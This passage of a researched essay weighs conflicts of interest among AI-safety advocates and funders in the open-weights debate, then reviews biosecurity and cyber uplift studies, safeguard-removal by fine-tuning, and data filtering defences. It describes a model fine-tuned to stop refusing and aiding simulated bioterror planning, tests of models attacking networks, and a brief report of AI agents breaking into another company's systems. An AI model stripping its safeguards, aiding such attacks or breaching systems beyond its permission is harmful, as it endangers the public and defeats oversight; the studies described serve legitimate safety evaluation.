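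Hinton has a more recent tie to two early investors in Anthropic, a closed-model company. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (January 2026) announced a gift of US$700,000 to support his work as an ambassador for AI safety. The donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of the two investors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They now help pay for the advocacy of Anthropic's most famous supposedly independent ally. Hinton had been giving the same warnings for nearly three years by then, so the gift cannot explain why he gives them, though it may affect how many events he can attend.

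### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

O'Brien notes that of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, only Bengio didn't take a job with a technology giant. He did co-found Element AI, which made AI software for businesses, in Montreal in 2016. ServiceNow, an American software company, agreed to buy the company in 2020 for a reported US$230 million and took Bengio on as a technical adviser.

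Element AI never sold access to a frontier language model, and Bengio parted with it two years before ChatGPT appeared. Readers can check his declarations of interest for any shares or fees he kept from ServiceNow. Any he kept would give him little reason to oppose open weights, because ServiceNow has published open models, including StarCoder, which it developed with Hugging Face.

He also holds public advisory posts. Government of Canada (2025) named him as an adviser to an alignment research project that it funds with Britain. The project offers researchers grants and computing power and brings in private investors for companies that sell alignment products. Such a post gives him no particular reason to protect OpenAI or Anthropic from open competitors, though an adviser could steer money towards his friends.

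Bengio has a much bigger interest in LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor other AI systems and stop them from doing harm. Its first US$30 million came from donors including Open Philanthropy (the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt set up with his wife. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that a grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than US$35 million.

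Governments then became the main backers. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) listed LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero that same month, and that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the lab wanted to grow to more than 200 staff.

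On 16 September the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, though LawZero (2026) described the amount as "up to" that figure. In his open letter the next month, Bengio put the commitment at more than $200 million, presumably in US dollars, which is about six times the total LawZero had previously said it had raised. He added that LawZero had a plan to "secure billions more". Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that some of the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing equipment in Canada.

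Bengio has an institutional stake through LawZero, even though it has no shares for him to sell. Officials will give it billions only if they believe that today's AI is dangerous and that his approach might make it safe. If someone showed that ordinary models were harmless, LawZero would lose its purpose and its staff would lose their jobs. Bengio therefore has more reason to find AI alarming than he had in 2023. Andrew Ng had this sort of interest in mind when he complained about nonprofits that raise money by frightening people.

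It is less clear whether LawZero also gives Bengio a reason to oppose open weights. Its monitor would be more useful if the most capable models stayed closed, because it can protect the public from a closed model as long as the owner keeps it switched on, whereas anyone who downloads a model can run it without the monitor. But the *Guardian* reported at the launch that LawZero would begin by training its systems from open-source models, so it also benefits when other people publish theirs. It also competes with the leading closed companies for researchers and computing power, and would suffer if new rules made those companies harder to challenge.

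LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to avoid pressure from the market and governments. The September agreement makes its independence from governments harder to believe. Solomon called Scientist AI "homegrown innovation" and praised it for strengthening Canada's sovereign AI capacity. Ministers who have funded a national project may expect its founder to criticize their policies less. But Canada and Germany want to depend less on foreign technology, which gives them little reason to help American companies get rid of their free competitors.

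Bengio wrote to researchers at the leading companies, urging them to leave. He told them that LawZero and similar organisations answer to no shareholders, but lack time "and people like you". The letter went against the closed companies' interests, but it was also partly a recruitment advertisement, so he stood to gain if it succeeded.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, faced a more specific accusation of a conflict of interest. In 2024 the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models, open or closed, to take safety precautions and submit to outside audits. On 16 July, while legislators were still considering the bill, a start-up called Gray Swan, which sold tools for testing and securing AI models, launched publicly. Its website listed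 Hendrycks as a co-founder and "Chief Strategy Advisor".

Within days, Brandon Gorrell (2024) set out the conflict of interest in the online publication Pirate Wires. If the bill passed, developers would have to show that they had made their models safe. They would need tools like those Gray Swan sold, and might prefer to buy them from a company whose co-founder had helped draft the law. Gorrell added that Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government, which could help it if Britain passed a similar law.

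Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would only check whether a company had done what it said it would, as an accounting firm might, and would not judge whether its safety tests were any good. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to carry out these audits and that he was not involved in any such work. But according to the article, auditors need evidence to check, and a tool like Gray Swan's could supply it.

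Hendrycks's critics had the stronger argument here, because a company can profit from an audit requirement without doing audits. He had also testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan announced its plans, so many people who heard him support the bill would not have known about the company.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser without shares. The company said that it had no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. Scott Alexander later estimated on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the stake Hendrycks gave up was worth about $20 million. Alexander supported the bill, and shares in a newly launched start-up can't be valued reliably, but the stake could well have made Hendrycks rich.

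Hendrycks gave up the shares and kept supporting the bill, the opposite of what we would expect if he had backed it for the sake of the shares. He gave them up only after the story came out, so the decision is better evidence of his priorities than of his judgment in taking the stake. He may also have valued his reputation in Washington and Sacramento more than the money.

Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan would not have encouraged him to favour closed models. The company wanted to sell to developers of every size, and a company with a large open model would have needed testing tools as much as OpenAI did. Gorrell accused Hendrycks of standing to gain from safety regulation, which was true until he divested, but this does not support the claim that he was protecting incumbents.

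He advises Elon Musk's xAI, which develops frontier AI, for a salary of $1 a year and owns none of its shares, according to TIME. Fortune (2024) covered his links to Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. With almost no pay involved, the remaining influence is social, which James Kwak calls cultural capture.

### A few donors and many groups

Gorrell also reported that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. The *New York Times* described Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes the *Times* article at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

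Coefficient has paid for much of the research and advocacy on this side of the dispute. It has supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Elizabeth Seger wrote her paper on open-sourcing and Jonas Schuett ran his survey. It has also supported the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts about AI and epidemics. In biosecurity, it gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017. In November 2025 it awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist.

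Tallinn, the other frequently named donor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark and gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, an online grant database entry, lists about $2 million for that project in 2025 and $78,000 for Blueprint Biosecurity in 2024. Tallinn is one of the institute's large donors, but its biggest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

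AI safety is a fairly small part of what Coefficient does. It expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. But many AI safety groups depend heavily on Coefficient. Seger's paper, the epidemic survey and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying therefore count for somewhat less than three separate pieces of evidence, because one donor's judgment helped bring about all three.

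Coefficient's grants do not seem to depend on grantees opposing open-weight releases. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that people worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against such releases. Redwood had relied on Coefficient's funding from its early days, and Coefficient gave it the $36.6 million a few months after he published that argument.

Most of these grants are also too old to have resulted from Anthropic's success. Johns Hopkins received its money four years before Anthropic's founding. Tallinn was already giving to Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, when Fortune (2020) wrote about him.

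### The funders' own stakes in AI companies

The donors have financial connections to closed-model companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic and became its president.

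Karnofsky disclosed all this and said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning it. Amodei had pledged to give away 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares, but the pledge was not legally binding. Even if she keeps it, the remaining 20 per cent is a large stake for their household, and Karnofsky was helping to decide which AI safety groups got money. He has since left philanthropy, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. This is the closest tie between a major funder of AI safety and an incumbent.

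Moskovitz and Tuna bought shares in Anthropic early on, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 they transferred the shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman would not tell the *New York Times* which nonprofit it was.

The transfer removes the couple's personal gain but not necessarily the connection to Anthropic. If the nonprofit sells the shares and uses the money to fund AI safety groups, those groups will have more to spend when Anthropic does well. His refusal matters because outsiders can't check this without knowing where the shares went.

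Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He said this on the day Anthropic went public, which an investor hoping for the highest price would hardly have done. He made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which was building its AI strategy around open weights in 2023 and 2024. Any Meta shares he still held then would have given him a reason to support open weights.

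Tallinn has kept more of a financial interest. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that the investment has made him a billionaire. Yet in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A pause would have hurt Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI. His stake might still make him more willing to accept rules against its open competitors, so he doesn't qualify as an independent advocate.

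### What the flotation changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Before the flotation, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away.

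The company employs about 5,300 people and adds shares of its own when they donate theirs. Some of them belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and has long treated AI as one of the biggest dangers. Their donations could soon exceed what Moskovitz and Tuna have spent on AI safety.

An indirect financial tie to Anthropic could matter much less than a direct one, as two invented examples show. Suppose a nonprofit gets half its budget from a foundation that keeps a fifth of its wealth in Anthropic shares. If the shares lose half their value, the foundation becomes 10 per cent poorer, and if it cuts all its grants in proportion, the nonprofit loses 5 per cent of its budget. Suppose another nonprofit lives entirely on donations of Anthropic shares from the company's staff. The same fall would cost it half its budget. The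 first nonprofit could criticise Anthropic without much worry, but the second would have to consider how its donors might react.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a similar point about audits. OpenAI brought in Redwood after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Greenblatt spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. If such investigators come to rely on gifts of AI shares, a crash would shrink their budgets just when people most wanted their scrutiny.

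Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, denies that it belongs to Anthropic's camp. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stake in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI, and argued that philanthropists must fund this work because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects much of the new money to pass through it, so Berger's claim of independence will soon be tested more than it has been so far.

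Little of this money can have influenced the dispute yet. Many employees may not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Hinton, Bengio and Seger stated their positions years before that. But expecting money can affect people before it arrives. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion partly because it expected far more funding for such work. AI safety groups can make the same forecast, which is a reason to look more carefully at what they say about Anthropic and open weights from now on.

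So far, AI safety organisations don't seem to take the positions that would suit donors who wanted to protect their Anthropic shares. Those donors would want the groups they fund to support limits on open competitors and stay silent about slowing down the leading companies. Alexander found most AI safety organisations neutral on open weights, and several of them loudly demand a slowdown.

OpenAI also treats some of these groups as opponents. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the White House adviser David Sacks separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. It is hard to describe these groups as servants of the incumbents in general when one of the largest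 incumbents is attacking them, though a critic could answer that groups close to Anthropic would naturally annoy OpenAI.

### Interests that favour openness

Advocates of restraint have some interests that would lead them to favor openness. Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi wrote in July 2026 that open models are "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)". A professor who asks companies not to publish their best models is asking them to withhold tools that she and her students could use. If she considered only her own career, she would join the many academics who support openness.

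How much these advocates would sacrifice varies a good deal. Hinton no longer runs a laboratory, and Bengio will have LawZero's computing equipment. Bengio also accepts most current releases, and nobody can take back the models that academics already have. A typical professor would lose some future models under Bengio's policy and the very next one under Hinton's. The case for calling this a sacrifice is strongest for ordinary academics who still run experiments, such as some of those in Schuett's survey, who supported keeping powerful models closed at least as firmly as company staff did.

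Artzi deserves the same credit. He discloses that he works for Google DeepMind as well as Cornell. His research gives him a reason to favour openness, but he also has a reason not to, because Google's most capable models are closed. He defends open models anyway, while granting that the safety objections to them "are not invalid".

Attachment to one's own work can be a stronger influence than money, as Bengio's admission of motivated reasoning suggests. He recalled in his October letter that he used to tell himself any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He changed his mind only when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the field had advanced. For most of his career, he had an interest as a scientist in dismissing the danger, and accepting it meant admitting that he had helped to cause it. This makes his concern more credible than the same concern from someone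 who had always disliked AI, though reducing the risks of AI is now his life's work and could bias him the other way.

| Person or group | Known tie | Direction in which it would push |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Sold a company to Google in 2013 and worked there until 2023 | Towards closed models if he still owns Alphabet shares |
| Hinton | Investment in Cohere | Unclear on open weights; against strict regulation |
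| Hinton | US$700,000 gift from Good Ventures for his advocacy | Towards continuing to warn about AI |
| Bengio | Co-founded Element AI; advised its buyer, ServiceNow | Slightly towards openness, if any financial tie remains |
| Bengio | Leads LawZero, which seeks billions in funding | Towards seeing AI as dangerous; mixed on open weights; against the leading closed companies |
| Hendrycks | Owned part of Gray Swan until July 2024 | Towards safety testing of open and closed models alike |
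| Hendrycks | Advises xAI for $1 a year, without shares | Little financial push; possible social influence |
| Karnofsky | Married to Anthropic's president; now works there | Towards Anthropic's interests |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Moved their Anthropic shares to an undisclosed nonprofit | Unclear until they name the nonprofit |
| Tallinn | Became a billionaire through Anthropic | Towards limits on its open competitors; against a pause |
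| Nonprofits that expect gifts from Anthropic's staff | Future income that depends on Anthropic's share price | Towards sparing Anthropic from criticism |
| Academics who experiment on open models | Need the weights for their research | Towards openness |
| Artzi | Works for Google DeepMind; uses open models at Cornell | Both ways |

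## Experiments: what biosecurity and academic researchers found

A reader who distrusts Geoffrey Hinton because of his investments, or Yoshua Bengio because of his fundraising, can look at experiments, which other people can check. Since 2023, researchers outside the AI companies have tested whether language models help untrained people with dangerous biology, and whether developers can make open weights harder to misuse. The results are more mixed than the warnings suggest, and the largest trial did not show the effect its designers had expected.

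### The 2023 hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 17 people pretended to be bioterrorists. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in the field. They had to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy had wanted scientists to take offline in 2005. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it, so a real release would probably not spread.

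Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model. One was Meta's ordinary chatbot. Outside developers had trained the other, nicknamed "Spicy", not to refuse, and Gopal and colleagues had trained it further on virology papers. The researchers told participants to say openly that they intended to kill, so that the ordinary version would refuse almost everything, as a future model with excellent safeguards would. The difference between the two versions would then show what a criminal gains once the safeguards are gone.

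Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The ordinary version almost always refused them, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. Nobody put together a complete plan in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful, but its invented facts and references wasted a lot of their time. When participants missed a piece of information, the researchers asked Spicy for it themselves, and it could supply the answer every time.

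Gopal and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish. But they concluded that future models would be, however good their safeguards, because anyone with the weights could cheaply remove those safeguards. Hinton's argument about the cost of training applies here, because training Llama 2 had used about $5 million worth of computing, while making Spicy cost about $200.

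The hackathon was a weak test of that conclusion. Spicy's developers had built it not to refuse, so it was bound to be more forthcoming than the ordinary version. The model's usefulness was in doubt beforehand, and the result on that question was mixed because nobody finished. No result from Llama 2 could have proved the researchers wrong about future models.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the work. Most of the researchers were from MIT or SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Several had written open-source software, and the paper says they "profoundly regret these findings".

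### The missing search group

Critics soon objected that nobody in the hackathon had worked with a search engine alone. The researchers had compared a willing chatbot with an unwilling one, which is weak evidence about marginal risk because a real criminal could also use a library. The researchers themselves wrote that published sources contain enough information to work out several feasible ways of obtaining the virus, and that Spicy could guide a user through the easiest one in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. One critic remarked that somebody able to spot those mistakes may not need the chatbot.

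One of the paper's co-authors replied online that a search group for comparison would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it. The co-author agreed that without it, the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. This was a large concession, because readers could easily have taken the paper as evidence of such an increase.

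The co-author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a good model is useful because it works like a cheap expert tutor. It can explain a method and help a student whose experiment has failed, while a search engine does neither. Another co-author added that a few hours with such a tutor might persuade someone to attempt an attack they would otherwise have thought impossible.

The critics asked why anyone would run a small experiment on a model that was not dangerous if the argument was about the future. The first co-author called this a reasonable criticism and said that policymakers grasp the point more easily when they can see non-experts trying it. That answer seems honest, but it makes the hackathon more of a demonstration than an experiment.

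The critics' best point was that keeping weights private achieves little if the danger lies in innocent questions, because closed models answer those too. Most of what a student asks a tutor is innocent, such as how to check whether an experiment has worked. The co-author thought that companies with closed models could prevent much of the harm by checking who their customers are and refusing the most revealing questions.

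Gopal and colleagues withheld the full chat logs and blacked out the key steps, though they offered further logs to researchers with a legitimate reason to see them. This was sensible, but it means most readers have to take more on trust than they would with an ordinary experiment. Biosecurity researchers often face this problem because the details that would let others check their work may also help an attacker.

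### Adding a comparison group

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government. RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each team either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big 64 per cent of the time.

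This null result came from outsiders and went against the hackathon's message, but it was weak evidence of safety. Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and still had their safeguards, which hindered some participants.

In 2025 Jasper Götting of SecureBio and his colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, published the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each question requires picking out every true statement from a list, so guessing seldom works. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. They averaged about 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, did better than 94 per cent of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

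A high score shows that a model can give good written advice, but not that a beginner could get that advice from the model, recognise it as good and carry it out. Two studies from February 2026 looked at these further steps. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, called them the most rigorous attempts yet to base the debate on empirical evidence.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied beginners doing computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions, some with AI models and some with the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks under one of the same two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

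People using AI models got a little over 17 per cent of the answers right, compared with about 5 per cent for those without. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure compares odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which slightly overstates the effect. The percentage of right answers was about three and a half times as high with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, which was better than the virologists' score.

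Only one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design exercise, showed no benefit. People with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it scored 58. Everyone had received the most important scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models little to add. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result hard to interpret. If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right material, which a patient person can do without AI.

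About 90 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The main models were closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This supports the critics of the hackathon, who had said that closed models would answer the useful questions too. It is also awkward for closed-model companies, whose main safety argument for keeping weights private is that they can control users. Seven of the 19 researchers came from SecureBio, which has warned about open weights since 2023, yet they published the finding. The two lead researchers worked for Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, so the study was not entirely the work of people outside the industry.

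### A trial in a real laboratory

Yann LeCun had argued that a poisoner with a chatbot would still have to do the hard laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use AI models as well.

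Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial is therefore a rough guide to what an open model of the same ability could do for a beginner.

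Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. These precautions made it hard for the team's expectations to bias the result.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

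Other measures showed hints of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was slightly larger and statistically significant (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so one result like this could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

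Too few people completed the core tasks for the trial to be conclusive. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent to complete them without AI and 40 per cent with it. Only five people in the internet group did, so about 13 in the AI group would have needed to for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models, but a small one remains possible.

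People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. This is a small reason not to rely on impressions of what models can do, including those of famous scientists. Experts and forecasters had also overestimated the models' effect, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses.

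The trial's funders were the Packard Foundation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that advised on the design and authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over how the team ran the trial. AI company staff also helped, including Anjali Gopal, the first-named author of the hackathon paper, who by then worked for Anthropic. Her move does not show why she reached her conclusions in 2023, but it can raise the same suspicions as a bank regulator taking a job at a bank.

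The companies' funding produced little evidence that they could use against open weights. The independent researchers accepted a test whose result could weaken their own case for caution. Götting and Lennart Justen, another of the hackathon's researchers, were two of the three people who decided which participants had attended enough sessions, without knowing which group each person was in. Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports the null result before the positive trend.

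In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Luca Righetti of METR, who helped to lead the trial, says that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This is reasonable, because safeguards take time to build and the models in the trial were already out of date when he wrote. But a sceptic could object that the result changed nobody's advice, and that if researchers recommend safeguards whatever they find, their experiments are not what persuades them. Righetti's position would be more convincing if the people calling for restraint said in advance what result would make them less cautious. He also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect in the real world, and he would like a new one every six months.

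### Government tests of an open model

All the models in the laboratory trial were closed. The best independent evidence from 2026 on an open model concerns hacking. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, around the time Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), did not cover biology.

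The institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network through a long series of steps. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the best open model at hacking as of June, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so these averages do not mean that Kimi K3 was 60 per cent as capable as the American models. The institutes concluded that, given access to a network and told to attack it, Kimi K3 could break into small companies with weak defences.

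Taxpayers fund both institutes, and neither sells a model. The American government does have a motive for finding fault with Chinese technology, but the test found American closed models much better at hacking, a result that someone trying to make a Chinese open model look bad would have no reason to invent. The institutes also compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, an open model that criminals could already download. The marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3 therefore depends on the difference between steps 11 and 17, and on how many real companies a hacker could break into with Kimi K3 but not with GLM-5.2.

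### Making open weights safer

Some people who worry about open weights have spent years trying to make them safer to publish. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because ordinary safety training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models from the start. They trained several small models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed such material. A program first checked each document for words from a list of suspicious terms, and about 92 per cent of documents passed. In one version of the method, the researchers discarded the rest. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

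The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text related to biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 rounds of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

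The experiment could easily have failed if the models had learned the filtered material quickly anyway, or had lost their general knowledge of biology along with it. The researchers also reported a related technique that they could not get to work, and said that filtering has serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and none of the defences they tried could stop an attacker who combined several methods. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones, which may need more thorough filtering.

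The team came from the University of Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit known for publishing open models. They put their models and code online, so other researchers can repeat the attacks instead of taking the results on trust, as they largely must with the hackathon.

Anyone campaigning against open competitors would have little reason to do this work, because such a campaign benefits if people believe that nothing can make open weights safe. The filter gives open developers an answer to their critics, and it is too cheap to keep a small company out of the market.

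In Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the signatories include people from both sides of the dispute. Bengio, Hendrycks and Elizabeth Seger joined Rishi Bommasani, one of the critics who had asked for better evidence of marginal risk, and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face. They list 16 unsolved problems, which fall into five areas:

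- choosing training data so that models do not learn dangerous skills;
- training models to resist tampering;
- testing how dangerous a model becomes after someone tampers with it;
- releasing models in stages;
- finding out where open models go and how people use them.

Casper and colleagues do not promise that solving these problems would make open release safe. They write that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing one slow and expensive. They also report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

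Filtering seems to work best for whole areas of science. It has done little to stop models from producing toxic language, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether it can help with hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. This gap is serious because open models are already good at hacking. A newer technique called weight locking alters a model's weights so that further training restores less of a restricted ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports some success with weight locking in open models that work with genomes.

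This research has its own conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, one of Casper's co-authors, co-founded the testing company Gray Swan and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A company could also misuse the list of problems to lobby for a law banning open release until all 16 are solved, which might never happen. But the paper calls for more research, and for developers to be more open about their methods and test results as well as their weights.

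### Whether company tests find something different

If companies exaggerated the danger to protect themselves, their tests should have more alarming results than outsiders' tests. So far, the results seem to depend more on the year and the kind of task than on whether a company or an outsider ran the test. OpenAI's early trial of GPT-4 and a RAND study from about the same time both found no statistically significant benefit to people planning a biological attack. Later models helped people a good deal more with written work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that 33 biologists with doctorates did significantly better at planning a catastrophic scenario with AI than with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully viable. Zhang and colleagues, working mostly with beginners, also found a large improvement.

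Companies tend to run trials with smaller groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials, including some of Anthropic's, had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic partly relied on such trials when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The much larger laboratory trial, which included the same model, found no significant benefit. Both results can be true, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. But a reader who saw only the company's results would be more worried than one who saw both.

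OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, is a useful case because the company had an incentive to find little risk. It sells closed models, but it wanted to release these openly. Before the release, it tested how dangerous the larger model could become if someone tampered with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, summarises the findings. On questions about practical laboratory skill and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add some new biological capability, but released it anyway.

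An outsider applying the test of marginal risk might well have made the same decision, since similar models were already public. But a company that wants to release a model gains by choosing a flattering measure. Reflection AI, an American start-up, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. In the abstract of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company highlights that Beam refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. A refusal rate is little guide to what a copy could do after someone trained the refusals away. Reflection AI also had outside firms, including Gray Swan, test Beam, so open developers do use such services.

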